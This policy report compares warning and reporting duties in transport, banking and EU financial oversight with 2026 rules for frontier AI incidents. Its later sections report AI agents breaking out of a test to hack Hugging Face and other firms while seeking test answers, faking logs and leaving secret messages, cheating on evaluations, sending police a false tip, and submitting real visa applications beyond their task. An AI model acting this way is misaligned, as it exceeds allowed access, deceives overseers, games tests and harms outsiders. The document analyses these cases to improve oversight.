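The experience of countries that did less is better evidence, and it counts somewhat against the idea that the world was close to disaster. But many of these countries depended less on computers, and those that started late could copy repairs others had already worked out. They also had help. USINFO's *International Y2K Cooperation Center Final Report* (2000) describes a centre that the United Nations sponsored and the World Bank funded to reduce the effects worldwide.

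It was easier to find out whether the faults existed, because a programmer could set a computer's clock forward and see what happened. A bank regulator in 2005 had no similar way to test what house prices would do by 2008. It was still uncertain whether many small failures would combine into a large one.

Even if the threat was serious, Koskinen may not have made much difference. Companies would lose money if their computers failed, and their competitors could not repair them, so they had good reason to act without being asked. Congress also threatened legislation, and under that pressure the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, redoubled its efforts to raise awareness.

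A coordinator probably helped most where people knew little about the problem. Bennett's Senate subcommittee had struggled to reach industries other than banking, and Koskinen said in January 2000 that most of the businesses still at risk had five or fewer employees.

Naming one body settles who is responsible for a danger, but that was not enough in the two British cases. The FSA did not use the power it had, and the health department had too little power. The American effort ended well when the people who had to make the repairs already wanted to.

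### Ninety days to reply

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules. The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* therefore requires the Secretary to give a formal written reply to each recommendation the NTSB sends him within 90 days. The reply must say whether he will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all.

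The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens this to 30 days for recommendations the NTSB considers urgent, and requires the department's agencies to keep the NTSB informed about every open recommendation. The Secretary must also report to Congress each year. The NTSB must send its comments to the Secretary and to committees in both houses within 90 days of that report, and it notifies Congress if the report is missing, according to FindLaw's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*.

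On paper, this arrangement passes all four tests. The Secretary is a named recipient, his department can regulate most forms of transport, he has a deadline, and two outside bodies see his answer. But the consequences of a poor answer are mild. The NTSB can criticise it in public and complain to Congress.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the department, has responded to the NTSB's recommendations in quite different ways. According to a fact sheet reported in Flying, the FAA was acting on recommendations about tired flight crews and mechanics, and about air tours in Hawaii and Alaska. It was not considering a requirement for crash-resistant recorders on certain turbine-powered aircraft, and it planned to ask operators about voluntary monitoring of flight data. The NTSB also wanted charter and commuter airlines to have formal systems for managing safety. The FAA offered only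 a voluntary programme at the time, but issued a rule in 2024 requiring these systems.

The NTSB has often said that recipients accept a little over 80% of its recommendations. That sounds impressive, but it depends on how the NTSB counts. PHMSA's *Aviation Recommendations*, from the federal regulator of hazardous materials transport, lists the labels that the NTSB gives to recommendations that are still open:

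- The response is acceptable.
- The recipient has proposed an acceptable alternative.
- The response is unacceptable.
- The NTSB has received a response.
- The NTSB is waiting for a response.

The NTSB grades the responses, so recipients can't declare their own answers satisfactory. But while a recommendation is open, an "acceptable" response may be only a plan, and an accepted alternative may fall short of what the NTSB first wanted. An acceptance rate also counts a sentence added to a manual the same as new equipment for thousands of aircraft. If recipients accept the cheap recommendations and refuse the expensive ones, the rate will be high even if most of the danger remains.

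The overall rate is also little help in judging the duty to reply, because the NTSB also sends recommendations to companies, states and trade associations, which the 90-day rule does not cover. A better test would compare similar recommendations sent to recipients who must reply and recipients who need not. If both groups accepted about the same share, the duty would be adding little beyond paperwork.

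The recommendations are also easier to accept than most warnings because they usually come after an accident, when investigators have physical evidence of the cause and can propose a specific repair. The Federal Reserve had no housing collapse to investigate in 2001.

When the department will not adopt a recommendation, the NTSB can turn to Congress. The NTSB had recommended that aircraft carry equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft. In 2026 it compared two bills with that recommendation and concluded that one would require the equipment in all the airspace the NTSB had listed, and the other in none of it.

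### Act or explain

After the financial crisis, the European Union created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to watch for dangers to the financial system as a whole. The ESRB can issue warnings and recommendations. Neither is legally binding, but a recommendation, unlike a warning on its own, comes with a duty to "act or explain". According to the ESRB's *Summary compliance report* (2021), recipients must tell the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB what they have done, or justify doing nothing.

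In 2019 the ESRB sent warnings about housing to Germany, France, the Czech Republic, Iceland and Norway, and recommendations to Belgium, Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg real estate facing medium-term vulnerabilities*. These are much closer to the American warnings of 2005 than anything the NTSB writes, because they concern a housing crash that may never happen.

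Two years later the ESRB sent recommendations to Germany and Austria as well. It may have decided that the German authorities had not done enough about a warning they had no duty to answer. The danger may also have grown.

The process is slow. The ESRB adopted the six recommendations on 27 June 2019, and the first replies were due sixteen months later, on 31 October 2020. It published its third and final assessment, the *Compliance report* (2023), more than four years after the recommendations. If the NTSB had sent recommendations to the American transport secretary on the same day, the secretary would have had to reply by the end of September 2019.

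The ESRB sets standards for each recommendation and grades each recipient against them. For one of the Belgian recommendations, it checked whether the authorities had introduced legally binding limits on borrowers, whether the limits were proportionate to the risk, and whether the authorities had reported on them properly. The grades run from fully compliant to non-compliant. A recipient that does nothing can still pass if it gives a good enough reason.

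Suppose ten countries receive a recommendation, six act, and four give good reasons for not acting. All ten count as compliant. This fairly measures whether they did their duty, but a reader of "100% compliance" may think that all ten have dealt with the risk.

In 2024 the ESRB graded every recipient of one recommendation as fully or largely compliant, according to A&O Shearman's *European Systemic Risk Board Assessment of Implementation of its Recommendation* (2024). The recommendation concerned the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times. EU law already required the recipients to set the buffer, and the recommendation only guided them in doing so. Their compliance is therefore poor evidence that a duty to explain persuades anyone to take an unwelcome step.

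The ESRB's arrangement has a named recipient and a distant deadline. National law determines whether the recipient has enough power. The outside check is weaker than it looks because the governors of the national central banks sit on the ESRB's board and some of their institutions receive its recommendations, so they are partly judging their colleagues and themselves.

A duty to answer warnings reliably produces answers. But neither the NTSB's acceptance rate nor the ESRB's grades show that such a duty would have changed the Federal Reserve's decision on its staff's mortgage rule in 2001.

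### A trigger that fires when capital falls

American bank regulators have worked under an automatic trigger since the early 1990s. After a wave of bank and thrift failures, GAO studied how regulators had dealt with troubled banks. It concluded in *Bank Supervision* that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases. GAO proposed a "tripwire" that would force regulators to act when a bank engaged in specific unsafe practices.

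Congress passed a law in 1991 that tied the mandatory steps, known as prompt corrective action, mainly to a bank's capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors or the deposit insurance fund do. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the thresholds that applied during the financial crisis.

| Category | Total capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, as a share of all assets |
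|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of all assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money, and risk-weighting counts safer assets at less than their full value. A bank must meet all three minimums to stay in one of the top two categories. An undercapitalised bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital. Regulators must impose harsher measures as its capital falls further, and they generally have to close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days.

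A bank can fall through all these categories quickly. Ignoring risk-weighting, a bank with $100 million of assets and $5 million of shareholders' money starts in the best category. If it writes off $1.1 million of bad loans, its capital falls to 3.9% of its assets and it is undercapitalised. If it writes off $3.1 million, or about 3% of its original assets, its capital falls below 2% and it enters the worst category, in which regulators must prepare to close it.

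The arrangement meets all four tests of ownership and goes further by requiring the regulator to act as well as reply. Each bank has a main federal regulator with the legal power to intervene. The law sets the deadline for closure, and inspectors general and GAO review what the regulators did.

GAO followed the 569 banks that fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010.

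| Position at the end of September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the official list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved, at little or no cost to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Open and no longer in trouble | 30 |

Congress intended the trigger to protect the insurance fund, but all 270 banks that failed after entering the process cost the fund money. Another 25 failed without entering it. The median loss was 27.7% of assets for failed banks that had been through the process and 29.1% for those that had not. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found that the process may have reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

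The trigger produced few obvious false alarms. Only about 5% of the banks were open and out of trouble at the end, and some of those may have recovered because regulators stepped in. The scarcity of false alarms suggests the threshold was too low. A higher threshold would have caught more banks while they could still be saved, but it would also have put some healthy banks through costly and unnecessary measures, as GAO acknowledged.

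Capital is a late signal because borrowers stop paying before a bank records the losses. In early 2008, troubled loans made up 4.5% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.3% at similar healthy banks. GAO found that such measures could give one or two years' warning.

Regulators had usually noticed that a bank was in trouble before it failed. Of 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list within two years of failing, and the median time between joining the list and failing was 631 days. Regulators were often much slower to act. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days, and 28% had faced none until their last 90, not counting any action under the trigger. For banks that failed later, these figures fell to about 22% and 8%.

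The watch lists look more damning in hindsight than they would have at the time, since many banks on them presumably survived. But regulators did not need to be certain that a bank would fail before taking enforcement action, because an action can be as mild as a written commitment from the bank's directors.

Regulators told GAO that the process was not designed for such a steep decline. Nearly half of the 270 banks failed after being undercapitalised for no more than two quarters. The banking regulators' inspectors general similarly concluded in Federal Reserve OIG (2011) that regulators had applied the trigger properly, but that the sudden downturn and the trigger's reliance on capital had limited its effect.

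GAO's comparison of failed banks also leaves out some of the benefits. Banks often held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and the comparison excludes any that survived because of that capital. The process also helped state regulators close hopeless banks when others were pressing them to wait.

### Two banks that never tripped the wire

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within two days of each other in March 2023. Both had strong capital, so the trigger never applied. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent had common equity equal to 12% of its risk-weighted assets, more than the average for banks of its size. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) put the likely cost of the two failures to the insurance fund at $22.5 billion.

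Regulators had been writing to both banks about their problems since 2018. Silicon Valley Bank had 17 unresolved supervisory concerns at the end of 2019. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed. In 2018, the FDIC recommended that Signature improve its plans for a shortage of cash. Those recommendations were still open in 2023, and the FDIC issued an enforcement action the day before the bank failed.

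When the trigger did not apply, examiners had to use their judgment. The Fed's procedures required them to consider how many concerns were open but set no limit on the number. Fed officials defended this by saying that stricter criteria would limit examiners' discretion and leave them little room when new risks emerged.

GAO wants Congress to add triggers for other dangers, such as poor management or heavy exposure to interest rates. FDIC officials thought these would cost little to introduce but warned that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one. GAO's own 2011 model supports that warning. It treated large holdings of securities as a sign of safety because a bank can sell them quickly. At Silicon Valley Bank, securities were a source of the trouble because rising interest rates had cut their value.

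An automatic trigger can force officials to act on a danger that somebody thought to measure in advance, but only once the measurement shows it. In other cases, these regulators still had discretion, and they often waited.

Congress and the regulators have been slow to change this. The Dodd-Frank Act directed the Fed to set standards for earlier intervention at large bank holding companies. The Fed proposed a rule in 2012 but never completed it. After GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider more triggers, they set up a working group and decided not to ask Congress for any. GAO took the idea to Congress in March 2024. According to GAO, Congress had not acted by February 2026. In August 2026, the Fed's staff were still reviewing their rules on when to step in.

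## AI warnings in 2026 and who had to act on them

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow to act, but it was clear which agencies were responsible for the bank. No American agency provides comparable supervision of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In 2026 these companies were often the first to learn that one of their models had done something dangerous, and they mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when.

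Warnings about AI came in three forms that year:

- incidents and near misses, in which an AI system did something harmful or unauthorised, or came close to it
- evaluators' findings about what a model is able or inclined to do
- forecasts and appeals from experts, employees or politicians who expected worse and wanted somebody to act

An incident is the hardest kind of warning to dismiss because it has already happened, whereas a forecast is much easier to doubt but leaves more time to prepare.

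### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. OpenAI was measuring how well these agents could hack and had meant to keep them in an isolated environment. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

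KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, days before OpenAI realised that its own test was the source. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The first public warning therefore came from the victim, which could describe the attack but not the test that had caused it.

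OpenAI acknowledged that it had already detected irregular activity in May, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the news site Mission Local. That activity may not have looked alarming at the time, but no rule clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone about it, so nobody outside the company had a chance to judge how serious it was.

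California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in that office, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

The law's definition makes this easier to understand. It has four categories of incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as a bodily injury. The fourth covers deception by a model, and an incident must meet three conditions to fall within it:

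1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
3. The episode demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably met the second condition, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, since nobody had yet reported whether the agents tried to hide their actions. In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That makes deception much easier to argue, but Snow had already given the state's view. The third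 condition would have been the hardest to meet in any case, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

A developer often has to investigate before it can tell whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen. Arnold and Llerena objected that incident reports are supposed to produce this information, so requiring it before a report is due makes little sense. Even a mandatory report would have given California very little information, since the law requires not much more than a date and a short summary.

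The Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow definition. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a fair point, because an office that received reports of every minor security problem could miss the serious ones. But the July breach was not minor. About 700 agents joined the attack, and OpenAI afterwards asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

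The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the hack. OpenAI also let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate events in the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, but no others. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Their report therefore could not establish how OpenAI had interpreted the irregular activity in May.

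OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The notice went to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that the AI Office judged the notice insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

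The same event therefore fell below California's threshold but led to an investigation in Brussels. The AI Office came closer than California's emergency office to owning the warning, because it read OpenAI's submission and demanded a better one.

### Delays in detecting and reporting incidents

Two other incidents show that a warning can be late for quite different reasons.

OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It waited a month to tell the Australian government and then emailed a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta describe. The email had no named recipient. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. The Australians could not check the portal for themselves until they knew about the breach,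 though a company has some reason to wait until it is sure of its facts, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time.

In July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and the police heard in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The police criticised the delay. A Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, said the company had concealed the tip for more than two months, but by Hoefer's dates, most of that time passed before Anthropic noticed it.

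A reporting deadline usually starts when the developer discovers the incident. If both companies had been required to notify the people affected within 72 hours of discovery, the Australian government would have heard almost four weeks sooner, but the Philadelphia police perhaps a week sooner. Anthropic would have had to watch its test models more closely to shorten the rest of the delay in notifying the police.

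Small incidents can also be warnings of larger ones. Another Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted visa applications there. It submitted one in May and 19 in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. If somebody had investigated the May application, they might have prevented the other 19.

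Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

GovAI points out that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, developers, hacked companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already required reports. This suggests that the reporting laws were not working well, but developers could have sent some reports that the public never saw, because SB 53 exempts reports from California's public records law (bill text on the law firm Sidley's website). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's committee on privacy and consumer protection, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

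### Evaluators who can publish a finding but not order a remedy

A few months before the July breach, METR reported that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. Arnold and Llerena present the Hugging Face attack as a more serious example of the same behaviour. The two look closely related in hindsight, but a reader at the time could reasonably have seen little connection between a faked screenshot and an attack on another company. METR published its finding publicly, and nobody was required to respond to it.

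Government evaluators do not necessarily have more power. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and found that it had invented false identities, contacted real people and tried to add malicious code to a widely used open-source project. According to TRT Haber, the Institute called this the most serious case of AI deception yet documented. GovAI also lists an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project among the year's incidents, but does not name the model.

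The Institute is part of a government department, and it tests models and works to improve testing methods. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* quotes the Institute's interim director on its focus within an international network of ten members, including the United States and the EU, which is to help partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". The Institute can publish its findings and tell ministers and the developer, but it is not a regulator and cannot order the developer to repair a model or keep it off the market. Britain also had no law on frontier models that let another body give that order.

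Developers may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model to testers who cannot punish them for what they find. But unlike the US transport secretary, who must answer the National Transportation Safety Board, Anthropic had no duty to answer the Institute, so the public could learn what the company had changed only if the company chose to say.

### Forecasts and appeals

A forecast of AI danger did once reach an official who had to decide, when a bill called SB 1047 came before California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in September 2024. The bill would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, to hire outside auditors every year and to be able to shut their models down. Eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". He vetoed it, and a year later signed SB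 53, which didn't require outside auditors or the ability to shut models down.

A bill is unusual among warnings because a governor must sign or veto it by a deadline, or it becomes law. Newsom could have acted alone and declined, so the outcome is hard to attribute to divided responsibility. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the July hack. He may be right, though he was defending his own bill while running for Congress. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the hack, since an annual audit can miss a weakness in one test. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, did not regret doing so, and Khanna argued that federal regulation would be better.

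By September 2026 the appeals had become more urgent. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development. Wiener and two other state lawmakers, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, had written their states' AI safety laws, but they asked the companies themselves to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent checks. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their reason, that advances in AI were "likely to exceed the current speed of government action".

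Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called for developers to pace new models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Any developer could slow down alone but might lose customers to the others. A pact would deal with that problem, but rivals would have to agree on its terms, as the banking agencies had to on the mortgage guidance of 2006.

President Donald Trump repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and said "negative forces" were behind the latest concerns, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. He nevertheless signed an accord with six AI companies on 29 September and created a task force on 4 October. The warnings of that summer may well have contributed to both decisions. But neither the president nor the companies had to answer the employees' letter or any other appeal, so the record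 does not show which appeals, if any, made a difference.

### Who must report, and who must act on a report

By the end of 2026 there were several rules and voluntary schemes for passing on warnings about frontier models.

| Rule or scheme | Who must report | To whom | By when | Must the recipient act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No duty to seek a remedy, though the office must report to the legislature and governor |
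| RAISE Act, New York, from the start of 2027 | Frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours | No duty to seek a remedy |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The AI Office | Without undue delay | It may investigate |
| EU AI Act, scientific panel | Nobody, but the panel's experts may send an alert | The AI Office | No deadline | The Commission may use its powers |
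| US practices of October 2026 | Nobody, beyond existing laws | CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, and the NSA | No deadline for voluntary reports | No |
| Developers' own thresholds | The developer's own testers | The developer's managers | Whatever the developer decides | As the developer's own policy provides |

The developer of a dangerous model is the obvious one to fix it, so a regulator does not always have to act. But none of these rules clearly requires the recipient of a warning to decide whether the fix is good enough.

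Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, and Fischer and Presta concluded that no AI breakout so far had clearly met that definition. New York and Illinois will therefore get faster reports than California, but not necessarily more of them. Illinois will also require outside safety audits.

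SB 53 also requires reports that don't depend on an incident. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large frontier developers must send the emergency office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could warn the state before anyone is hurt. But Arnold and Llerena noted that under rules of this kind, a company can reduce what it has to report by assessing risks less carefully if the law sets no minimum standard for assessments.

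The state also has to decide what to do with the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy. How officials would sort and prioritise incident reports was still undecided in November 2026. A developer that breaks the law can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, enforced by the attorney general, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The penalty gives developers a reason to report, but it does not apply to an office that receives a report and does nothing.

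Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the EU's scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then demand information, evaluate the model or require changes. Unlike the incident rules, this procedure lets outsiders give a formal warning before any harm occurs. But the Commission decides whether to use these powers, and the Act doesn't require it to act or explain why it hasn't, as those who receive the European Systemic Risk Board's recommendations on banks and housing must.

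Three federal bodies issued the American practices on 16 October: the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The National Law Review sets out their two new definitions. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. An agent that follows a hacker's hidden instructions does not cause a control incident under this definition, because someone instructed it.

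Hoefer notes that an event can be a control incident even if it affects no one outside the company. The definition would almost certainly cover the Hugging Face breach, and Hoefer thought the visa applications looked like a control incident too. This definition fits the incidents of 2026 best, but it belongs to a voluntary scheme, and the one in the mandatory state laws may cover none of them.

Under the practices, a company should notify anyone whose systems its agents compromised, and then send details of incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA. A candid report could expose the company to lawsuits because it would record what engineers knew and when. Hoefer thought this risk could discourage the most useful reports.

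Developers also set their own thresholds for how dangerous a model must be before they are committed to stronger safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk but does not prescribe a particular standard, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied and called the relevant wording in its framework ambiguous, Fortune (2026) reported. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

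When a model crosses its developer's own threshold, the warning clearly goes to the developer, which has full power over the model. But the developer also writes the threshold, tests the model against it and interprets the result, so an outside check matters more than in the other schemes.

### How Washington divided the work

In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order and a national security memorandum on AI. *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, by Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, describes how the two documents divided the main tasks.

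- The NSA, which handles electronic intelligence and the security of military networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". It bases this on a classified test of their hacking ability.
- The Treasury leads a clearinghouse that works with companies to find and fix software vulnerabilities. It also shares responsibility for the classified test and for a voluntary scheme under which developers let the government see models before release.
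- CISA directs the cyber defences of civilian agencies, helps operators of critical infrastructure obtain defensive tools, and works on the classified test with the NSA and the Treasury.
- CAISI, which already had voluntary testing agreements with frontier developers, has only a consulting role in the test and the voluntary scheme.
- Several White House offices coordinate or review the work.

Responsibility is less scattered than the list suggests. Three bodies share the classified test, but the NSA's director alone decides, based on its results, which models the scheme covers. If a model proved unusually good at hacking, there would be a named official to receive that finding.

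Most of these tasks, however, concern what people might do with a powerful model, or how to protect computers from attack. Horizon listed no office responsible for receiving reports that a developer's own agents had escaped a test. When that happened in July, several federal bodies had relevant expertise, but none was the obvious one to notify.

Capacity was also a problem. CISA had lost about a third of its staff within a year and was on its third acting director. The Treasury had done little work on AI policy before 2026. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency rather than the NSA should evaluate models, and wanted a larger role for CAISI.

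### CAISI in November 2026

CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, that autumn, after Trump told the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre's director had lost the job in April, within days of starting, and his replacement resigned a few months later. By November the head of NIST, its parent body, was acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

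The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. It also stopped publishing its AI safety research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Like the British institute, it cannot order anyone to fix the problems it finds, so its unpublished findings can have an effect only through the officials and companies that receive them privately.

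Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some critics feared that political appointees might soften or suppress findings the AI industry disliked. Others thought the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. A finding that goes straight to the White House reaches people with far more power than NIST has, but outsiders may never learn what it was or how officials responded.

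The October practices for developers nevertheless include sending voluntary reports to both CAISSI and the NSA. CAISSI has no permanent leader and a small budget, so it can collect the reports but may struggle to investigate them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The task force that Trump announced on 4 October, the Super Intelligence Force, has four leaders, as the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) records:

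- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and all four run other parts of the government as well.

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force told developers that they must report such incidents immediately and remedy the harm. It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force described reporting as a national security duty, but UA.News noted that coverage of the statement specified no penalty or way of checking compliance. So although the demand was strong and came from people close to the president, it was not yet an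 enforceable rule.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force put Michael in charge of designing a process for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The Force also planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, and commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Two days later, however, Clayton indicated in an interview that the Force was considering mandatory reporting, MeriTalk reported. He also rejected the idea that a developer could blame an autonomous agent for a hack, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

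The Force has 120 days to report to the president. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the days are counted from Trump's announcement. Stan counts from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, which would make it due on 12 February.

Michael is the closest the federal government has to an owner for warnings about escaped agents, because he has been assigned to build the channel. But he may not be the person who answers the warnings sent through it, and the Force has published no deadline for replying to individual warnings. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department can enforce existing laws, but many incidents may not break any. The Force answers to the president, who can remove its leaders but has himself dismissed many of the warnings.

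Meanwhile the companies were setting up their own controls under the September accord, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers, including internal controls on each model, an internal team to make sure the controls work and an independent external auditor. The last layer is a review by the company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

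On 3 December, officials met representatives of the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and agreed on dates. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could find a danger that managers had missed or played down, but the finding may go no further than the board unless the company also has to report it to the government.

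At the same meeting, the officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The government had taken a public position on a possible danger, though no rule required it to, and outside experts can now dispute that position.

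## Proposals for giving AI warnings an owner

Two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) described a hypothetical case in which employees at an AI company think their new model threatens national security but do not know whom in the government to tell. The paper recommended a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise such emergencies, government inspectors inside the companies, and a federal unit that would alert national security advisers. It also recommended that the government set triggers for its emergency plans, rehearse the plans, and settle which agency was responsible for what.

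Later proposals differ in which signals would count as a warning, who would receive it, what the recipient could do, how soon the recipient would have to respond, and who would check the response.

### One official in the White House

Jen Easterly, who led the cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed a single owner for AI warnings in an August 2026 opinion article, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). She called for a weekly council of technical leaders from the AI companies and top intelligence and security officials. The council would review incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, including those of foreign models, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what to do if it was true.

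The council would then write a classified assessment, with the evidence for and against each scenario, and send it to one senior White House official. That official would be accountable for what happened next, and could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

The best part of this plan is the range of signals it covers. A faked screenshot in one company's test and odd activity in another's might look trivial alone, but the same people would hear about both within days. Easterly had seen rival companies cooperate in a similar forum at CISA, though she said that forum had lacked "cadence and consequence".

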